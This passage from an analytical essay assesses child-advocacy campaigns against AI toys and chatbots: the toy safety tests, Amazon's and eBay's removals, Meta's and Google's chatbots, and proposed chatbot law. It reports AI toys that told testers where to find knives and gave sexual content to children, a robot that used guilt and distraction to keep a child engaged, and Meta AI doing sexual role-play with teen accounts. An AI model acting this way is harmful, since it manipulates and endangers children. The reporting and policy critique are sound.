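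Miko 3 did the most to discourage people from leaving. It told one researcher that it "would feel very sad if you went away". When another mentioned wanting to play with friends, it started a nursery rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the company had designed it to respond this way, but it also rewarded children with virtual gems for playing every day.

These tests show what the toys can do, which matters for a product aimed at five-year-olds, but not how often it happens at home. PIRG conceded that a child was unlikely to ask the questions that prompted Kumma's unsuitable answers, and the same toy often answered the same question differently. The questions about household objects are closer to ordinary play, since a small child might well ask where the matches are. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that a Common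 Sense Media test in January 2026 found more than a quarter of AI toy responses unsuitable for children, though any such rate depends on what the testers choose to ask.

In November 2026 PIRG published tests of seven toys, which Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) summarised. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal, gave researchers a list of ten places to look for knives. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row. Ropet's robotic pet photographed a researcher even when a setting meant to prevent this was on. But Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

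NBC News ran its own tests that month. *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that in those tests the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised for "safe roleplay" from the age of three, gave graphic accounts of massacres and defined gang rape. Other toys switched into Mandarin without warning or struggled to spell "apple".

### The makers' replies and the possible benefits

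FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys after PIRG's 2025 report, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Alilo promised a rigorous review in December 2025, but PIRG found the next year that Alilo's fix had not worked.

Miko defended its product in a statement to Giella (2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*), calling it an educational robot built around safety and parental control and pointing out that PIRG's 2026 report had named it the platform with the most consistent guardrails. PIRG's researchers had also found Miko 3 less likely to protest when they ended a conversation, and noted that parents could now turn the chatbot off entirely.

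OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet it let other companies use them in toys for young children. OpenAI said that its rules require those companies to keep minors safe, and that it gives them tools to detect harmful content and monitors for violations. Enforcing those rules depends on knowing who is using the models. When reporters asked about Alilo, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no activity from its domain, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

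The improvements in Kumma and Miko 3 weaken the case for permanently banning AI toys because they give bad answers, since companies can evidently fix some of those answers. The improvements do little to address the objection about friendship. Turkle argued in the 2025 announcement that nothing could make these products safe, because having an AI friend at all harms a child. If she is right, better guardrails could even make matters worse by giving parents more confidence in the toys. But this objection also has the least direct evidence, because there are no long-term studies yet of children who grow up with AI toys.

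Murray and colleagues cited a study in which talking to a chatbot improved results for elementary school children learning English as a foreign language, and suggested that chatbots might one day tailor lessons to each child. They added that researchers saw a need for systems built for specific educational goals, unlike the general-purpose models in the toys. The advisory called the educational benefits "minimal" but said a child might pick up some facts or vocabulary.

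Under the standard the FTC set in the Baby Einstein case, a company can't use a classroom study of a different product to support a promise that its teddy bear teaches. Fairplay's evidence has a similar gap, because studies of Alexa and companion apps don't establish what AI toys do to children. But a group advising parents to wait needs only to show a serious risk, whereas a company that promises learning or friendship should be able to support that promise.

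### The letter to Amazon and eBay

The advisory was aimed at parents. A year later more AI toys were on sale, and Franz shifted her focus to retailers. NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* reported in 2025 that she had worried from the start about products arriving "with no regulation and no research".

On 23 November 2026, Fairplay and more than 155 child advocacy groups and experts wrote to the chief executives of Amazon and eBay. Fairplay's allies included Set@16, the British group Alliance 4 Children, Zero to Three and Jonathan Haidt's The Anxious Generation Movement. Verghese (2026) announced the letter for Fairplay in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop*. The coalition had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site and, in late October, nearly 30 on its UK site. Many product titles included "for kids 3+", although the age settings on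 the same page were 16 to 18. Several sellers advertised that a toy could clone a family member's voice or track a child's "emotional growth".

The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to do four things:

- Suspend all listings of toys with built-in generative chatbots that companies market to children under 16, or that such children are likely to use.
- Keep the toys off sale until independent tests show that they are safe, including for children's psychology, development and privacy.
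- Stop sellers from marketing chatbots to children as friends or emotional companions, and correct contradictory age labels.
- Warn customers who have already bought the toys and offer them refunds.

The second demand would be so difficult to meet that in practice it comes close to an indefinite ban. A laboratory can check a toy for lead in an afternoon, but showing that the toy does not harm a child's development could take years. Companies might also change the toy in the meantime, since they can update its AI remotely.

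The coalition had a good reason to ask for the removal of the whole category. Alliance 4 Children said a plush bunny it tested had suggested that a child could consent to sexual touching. Amazon took the listing down, but the bunny was back 48 hours later under a different seller, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026). Amazon then removed it again.

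### Amazon's and eBay's decisions

Amazon initially answered that third-party sellers had to obey the law and that it supported "appropriate guardrails". By 2 December it was removing most of the toys. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) quoted Fairplay's announcement that Amazon was "far along" in removing them. Products from Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol disappeared from Amazon. The company also said that brands selling AI toys must now get its approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements.

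This gave the coalition much of what it had asked for, with some large exceptions. Amazon's removals covered only the United States and Canada. AI companions for adults stayed on sale, which was consistent with the letter, but Franz told Giella that a few children's toys had also "slipped through the cracks". Amazon did not publish its approval criteria, and its statement did not mention refunds. Preapproval also lets the toys return once Amazon approves them, whereas the coalition wanted independent testers to decide.

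The rule's effect depends largely on how well Amazon enforces it. Walmart told Giella that it already blocks AI toys for children that do not meet its certification requirements, but the Contixo cat was on its website until NBC asked about it.

eBay went further. On 4 December it prohibited, worldwide, "toys designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot", according to Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*. Franz welcomed the decision in Verghese (2026), in *Breaking News*, and urged Amazon to extend its own removals to the rest of the world.

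### Why Amazon acted

The coalition's letter can't explain all of Amazon's decision, which Fairplay presented as a victory for parents and activists. Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that by 20 November, three days before the coalition sent the letter, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled toys that PIRG had flagged. PIRG later said that Amazon had removed dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC had identified.

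NBC's influence is clearest at retailers other than Amazon. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to drop the Contixo cat after NBC reporters contacted them. Amazon, which had sold NBC the cat, did not reply and was still offering it on 17 November. But NBC kept asking, and TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) credits NBC with obtaining Amazon's statement on preapproval.

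The tests better explain why Amazon removed particular toys than why it removed nearly all of them. Amazon also removed Miko's robot, although PIRG had just found that it was improving. If Amazon had been reacting only to bad test results, it would have had little reason to drop the robot. The coalition had asked Amazon to remove the whole category, and nine days later Amazon was well on its way to doing so. Franz credited both the letter and PIRG's report.

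Amazon also had a legal reason to act. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16, starting on 1 January 2027. On 24 November, the day after the letter, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a five-year moratorium covering toys for children 12 and under. It takes effect on 22 February. Amazon would therefore need a way to identify and block these toys in two of its largest state markets. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the company would stop selling them in California when the law began.

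State law does not explain the removals in Canada, or why Amazon acted a month early, at the height of the Christmas season. Most likely, the tests made particular toys embarrassing to sell, while the letter and the coming bans made it easier to remove the whole category than to judge each toy. Amazon has not said which of these mattered most. Its preapproval rule may allow some of the toys back on its US site, but California's moratorium will keep the toys it covers out of the state until 2031.

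## Chatbots, schools and AI law: Golin's positions and the objections

In May 2025, six months before it warned parents about AI toys, Fairplay wrote to Meta and then to Google, asking both companies to keep their chatbots away from children. Golin spoke for the organisation both times. Fairplay now lists AI first among its campaigns, ahead of KOSA. The case against chatbots is harder to make than the case against AI toys. Some of Golin's demands cover everyone under 18, including 16-year-olds who may use a chatbot to revise for an exam, while a child loses very little by never owning an AI teddy bear.

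### Meta's AI companions

The letter to Meta followed a Wall Street Journal investigation, *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Reporters held hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and with user-created characters. Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play even with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and some of the characters posed as minors for adult users. People who had worked on the chatbots told the paper that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pushed to make the chatbots more engaging by loosening their limits, despite warnings from staff. Meta denied that he had resisted adding safeguards.

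On 7 May 2025, more than 80 organisations, including Fairplay, asked Meta to stop offering AI companions to anyone under 18 and to withdraw any that imitated a child (Fairplay, 2025). The signatories included the conservative Heritage Foundation and the consumer group Public Citizen. In Fairplay's *Over 80 organizations call on Meta to stop harming kids* (2025), Golin said AI companions "replace crucial human interaction and are unfit for kids".

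The coalition objected to the sexual content and to the attachment that AI companions encourage. As with AI toys, better filters could address only the sexual content. The evidence on attachment was less direct, because the coalition cited studies of adults who had become dependent on AI companions and inferred that children would cope worse. It also rejected the likely compromise, writing that no promises from Meta about parental controls or guardrails would be enough.

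Meta had told the Journal that its tests were "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". People of Color in Tech (2025) reported the company's estimate that sexual content made up 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000, of the responses its chatbots gave to under-18s over 30 days. That is rare, but the estimate doesn't measure how many children received such a response, and it has no bearing on attachment. Meta also blocked minors' accounts from sexual role-play with Meta AI, but the Journal found that the assistant still often allowed it when a user claimed to be underage.

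Meta announced larger changes later. In October 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) said that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' chats with AI characters and see which topics they discussed. The following January, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. This temporarily gave the coalition much of what it wanted, though teenagers kept the Meta AI assistant. Fairplay can claim only part of the credit. Twenty-eight state attorneys general had also written to Meta in May 2025, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role-Playing Feature* (2025), and Senator Markey asked the company that September to bar minors from its chatbots.

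When Meta announced in October 2025 that it would hold teenagers' accounts and AI chats to the standard of a PG-13 film, Golin told reporters that such announcements were about "forestalling legislation" and reassuring parents, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 Meta began showing parents the topics their teenagers raised with Meta AI. Golin replied in Fairplay's *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask* (2026) that the company should "pull the plug on chatbots for minors". He said the main function of Meta's chatbots was to manipulate young people into spending more time on its platforms.

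That claim goes further than the Journal's reporting, which said that Meta's product staff had tried, with little success, to steer users from companionship towards trip planning and homework. Golin's distrust of parental controls is better supported. A report Fairplay co-authored in 2025 found that nearly two-thirds of the safety tools Meta advertised for Instagram's teen accounts either did not work or did not exist.

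### Gemini for children under 13

A more familiar kind of case for Golin came in spring 2025, when Google emailed parents who used Family Link, its service for managing children's accounts, to say that children under 13 could now use its Gemini chatbot for homework or to make up stories. The Record's *New Google program targeting children with AI chatbot may violate FTC privacy* describes the arrangement as opt-out, meaning a child could start using Gemini and Google would then notify the parents, who could disable it. In the email, Google warned that children "may encounter content you don't want them to see" and advised parents to tell them not to enter sensitive information.

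On 21 May Fairplay and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked Google to suspend the rollout. In a second letter, EPIC and Fairplay (2025) asked the FTC to investigate whether Google was breaking COPPA by collecting children's data without verifiable parental consent. Golin said in Fairplay's *Advocates, child development experts urge Google to halt Gemini AI rollout* (2025) that the FTC must hold Google accountable if it went ahead with "a technology it admits may not be safe for kids". Google declined to comment to The Record but had said it would not train its AI on children's data.

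The legal argument was less certain than Golin made it sound. The Tech Justice Law Project, which campaigns against the same kinds of chatbots, warned that parents must consent to Family Link and that this blanket consent could make Gemini comply with COPPA. If so, the law would not address the coalition's other worry, that young children might come to depend on a chatbot for companionship or believe its mistakes.

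### Childhood Made by Humans

Fairplay has since grouped its AI work under the name Childhood Made by Humans. The campaign includes the toy advisory, a model law on chatbots and two demands from April 2026, one about videos and one about schools.

The first demand concerned "AI slop", meaning cheap, mass-produced AI videos. On 1 April Fairplay wrote to the heads of YouTube and Google with the support of 135 organisations and 102 experts. In Fairplay's *YouTube* (2026), the group cited a finding that 40 percent of the videos recommended after popular preschool shows contained AI-generated material. The coalition asked YouTube to:

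- label all AI-generated content;
- ban it from YouTube Kids and from videos made for children on the main site;
- stop recommending it to anyone under 18;
- give parents a switch to block it;
- stop investing in AI videos for children.

YouTube answered that it already limited AI content on YouTube Kids to "a small set of high-quality channels", let parents block channels and required creators to disclose realistic AI content. It was also developing labels for YouTube Kids. But the disclosure rule exempts clearly unrealistic videos, including animation, according to The Star's *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos* (2026). Fairplay objected that this left many AI videos unlabelled and that many of the children watching could not read a label.

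A ban on AI videos would be hard to enforce. Gioino (2026), in *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids*, reported that adults identify AI-generated content only about half the time. YouTube would therefore depend partly on creators to disclose how they made their videos, much as the 2019 privacy settlement depended on channel owners to label children's content. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Gioino that only about 5 percent of YouTube's videos for children under eight are of high quality. If she is right, people must have made many of the bad ones without AI, and a ban would leave those in place. Franz called AI videos an escalation of problems YouTube already had.

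Two weeks later, Fairplay called for schools in the United States and Canada to stop giving students generative AI products for five years. According to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), 120 organisations and 142 experts signed the statement. Five members of a working group in Fairplay's Screen Time Action Network wrote it. Under Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), schools should admit a product after the pause only if it can meet five tests:

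1. It improves learning without doing students' thinking for them or getting in the way of human relationships.
2. It shows "absolute safety", including on addiction, privacy, harmful content and mental health.
3. Students do not use it to cheat.
4. It gives enough weight to privacy, civil rights, ethics and the climate.
5. It never takes the place of a teacher, above all for vulnerable students.

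Any product that fails should stay out of schools permanently. Leonie Haimson of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, which signed the statement, told Fortune (2026) that it had taken more than ten years to ban phones from schools and that "we can't afford that again".

The coalition has good reason to ask companies to show that their products help students learn before schools buy them. CCFC had made the same demand of Baby Einstein. But no one could show that even a textbook or school bus is absolutely safe, and whether students cheat with a product depends partly on the students. A pause would also make it harder for companies to show that a chatbot improves learning, because students have to use it before anyone can find out.

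The statement is also inconsistent about the evidence. Its "what we know" section includes the claim that generative AI "undermines and erodes cognitive development". A few pages later, it lists the extent of the harm in schools among the things nobody knows and calls the long-term effects on children's thinking "a mystery". The second position is easier to defend and would still support caution. Not all teachers' groups want a pause. A task force of the National Education Association, a large teachers' union, recommended "equitable, ethical, and evidence-supported" adoption in NEA's *Five Principles for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education*.

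### The People-First Chatbot Act

The campaign also seeks a law that would apply to chatbots everywhere. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) wrote the model bill, *People-First Chatbot Bill*, on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay, and drafted it to survive the kind of constitutional challenge that had blocked California's design code. Legislators in seven states had introduced versions by July. On 9 July 2026 two Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, introduced a federal version, H.R. 9619, in the House, which sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

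The bill would not ban chatbots for minors. Under U.S. Congress' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), companies would have to:

- switch off, for users they know or should know are under 18, any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of death, a suicide attempt, a psychiatric emergency, emotional dependence or compulsive use;
- assess their chatbots for these risks every month and publish information about the results every quarter;
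- stop using anyone's chats to target advertisements, and stop training AI on minors' chats;
- get a parent's consent before processing a minor's chats;
- remind users every hour that they are not talking to a person.

The consent rule may be the most far-reaching for teenagers. The bill defines processing as any operation on a user's data, and a chatbot can't answer a question without processing it. Read literally, the rule would require a 17-year-old to get a parent's permission to use any chatbot. It would also rule out an opt-out arrangement like the one Google described to parents.

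The FTC, state attorneys general and injured users could enforce the act. A company that left a harmful feature on for a minor would owe at least $50,000 in statutory damages. The minimum would rise to $100,000 if emotional dependence or compulsive use resulted, and to $250,000 for a death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency.

Fairplay's *Childhood Made by Humans* explains the principle behind the bill as "chatbots are products, not people", and says that companies should answer for them as they would for a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to open. Treating chatbots as products avoids one difficulty with regulating social media. A social network can say that it only carries what its users post, but a chatbot's maker supplies the system that writes the reply.

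The airbag comparison does not justify everything in the bill. An airbag that fails to open is defective, but H.R. 9619 would let users recover damages without proving a defect. They could recover for any injury "caused through the use" of a chatbot, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. A court might narrow this, but as written it could cover someone who burns himself while following a good recipe from a chatbot. Companies facing that much risk might turn minors away. Golin has asked Meta to do that, but it would also deprive teenagers of uses that the bill would leave legal.

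In Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026), Brendan Bouffard, the organisation's lawyer who co-wrote the model, warned that without such a law the country could see "an unprecedented disaster" for young people's health.

### Golin on federal AI law

A month earlier, on 4 June 2026, Golin responded in Fairplay's *Statement* (2026) to a discussion draft of another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. He said the draft did nothing about several harms that chatbots and other AI services had already caused children, including suicide, sexual exploitation, and the mental health effects of compulsive use and unhealthy attachment. He also objected that it would encourage schools to use AI before anyone had proved it safe or effective, and that it might limit states' power to deal with AI harms.

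Golin wanted stronger protection for children, no incentives for untested AI in schools and no restriction on state child safety laws, but he did not ask Congress to abandon the bill. The condition on state laws matters a great deal to Fairplay because its model bill has spread through state legislatures, and California and New York have acted on AI toys ahead of Congress. H.R. 9619 would leave in force any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as it does. Golin's condition would seem to rule out accepting the White House's offer to support KOSA in return for preemption.

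In his statements on Meta, Google and federal law, Golin warns that AI endangers children through manipulation, dependence, sexual exploitation, and loss of privacy and human contact. The statements don't cover AI's effects on employment or the possibility of people losing control of it.

### The case against restriction

Ambrose (2026) makes the opposing case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose argues that lawmakers reflexively try to protect children from every new technology, and that they are now applying failed social media policies to chatbots. The report advises policymakers not to ban chatbots for minors, require age checks for everyone, ban targeted advertising or spread the "addiction" narrative. It recommends better parental controls, more research,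 measures for conversations about suicide, and a "child flag", a phone or computer setting that tells apps the user is underage.

The charge of moral panic is somewhat persuasive against Fairplay's more dramatic language, such as its prediction that, if AI companies have their way, children will learn only how to talk to chatbots and "consume slop". It is much less persuasive against the campaign as a whole. Each technology has its own risks, though earlier panics may have been foolish, and Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides and other violence show "a clear need" for effective chatbot regulation. The disagreement is over which rules to adopt and who should carry the burden.

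Ambrose thinks solutions to many of these problems should start with parents, because families differ and no single rule can suit them all. Golin had addressed that argument in April, before the report came out, when he accused Meta of adding to "parents' already full plates" instead of building a safe product. The child flag would reduce parents' work, since they would set it once for each device, but it is optional and wouldn't help a child whose parents never turned it on. Fairplay's bill puts the duty on companies. This would weaken privacy somewhat, because a company that "should know" a user's age has a reason to look for clues in what the user writes.

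The two sides also disagree about state laws. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026 and warned of a patchwork that would complicate compliance without protecting children. Many of those bills may never become law, but following different rules in different states is costly. H.R. 9619 would not remove that cost, since states could still pass stricter rules. Golin argues that AI harms change too quickly for states to give up the power to respond. Recent history supports him. Congress has yet to write a good national standard, which greatly weakens the argument for a single one. It still has not passed KOSA after four years, so a federal law that blocked state action could leave weak rules in place for years.

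Ambrose also warns that restrictions could cut children off from "beneficial tools". Mosseri and Wang made a similar argument for Meta, writing that AI can teach teenagers coding or graphic design and help them with difficult schoolwork, but they cited no studies. The best evidence of a benefit in Fairplay's own statement comes from language learning, where research has found chatbots promising in some areas and poor in others. Even Markey, who wants minors off Meta's chatbots until the company can show they are safe, wrote in a letter that chatbots "may provide real benefits" with proper training and oversight (Office of Sen. Markey, 2025).

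Fairplay replies that a potential benefit is only a theory. Emily Cherkin, who co-wrote the school statement, compares using AI in classrooms to a children's hospital prescribing an untested drug. The comparison supports testing, but regulators approve drugs that have side effects when the benefits are large enough. By that standard, Golin's case is strongest against companions that present themselves as a young child's friend, where the possible harm is serious and nobody has shown much benefit. It is weakest against a homework assistant for a 17-year-old, but his demand that Meta withdraw its chatbots from all minors would treat 17-year-olds and young children the same way.
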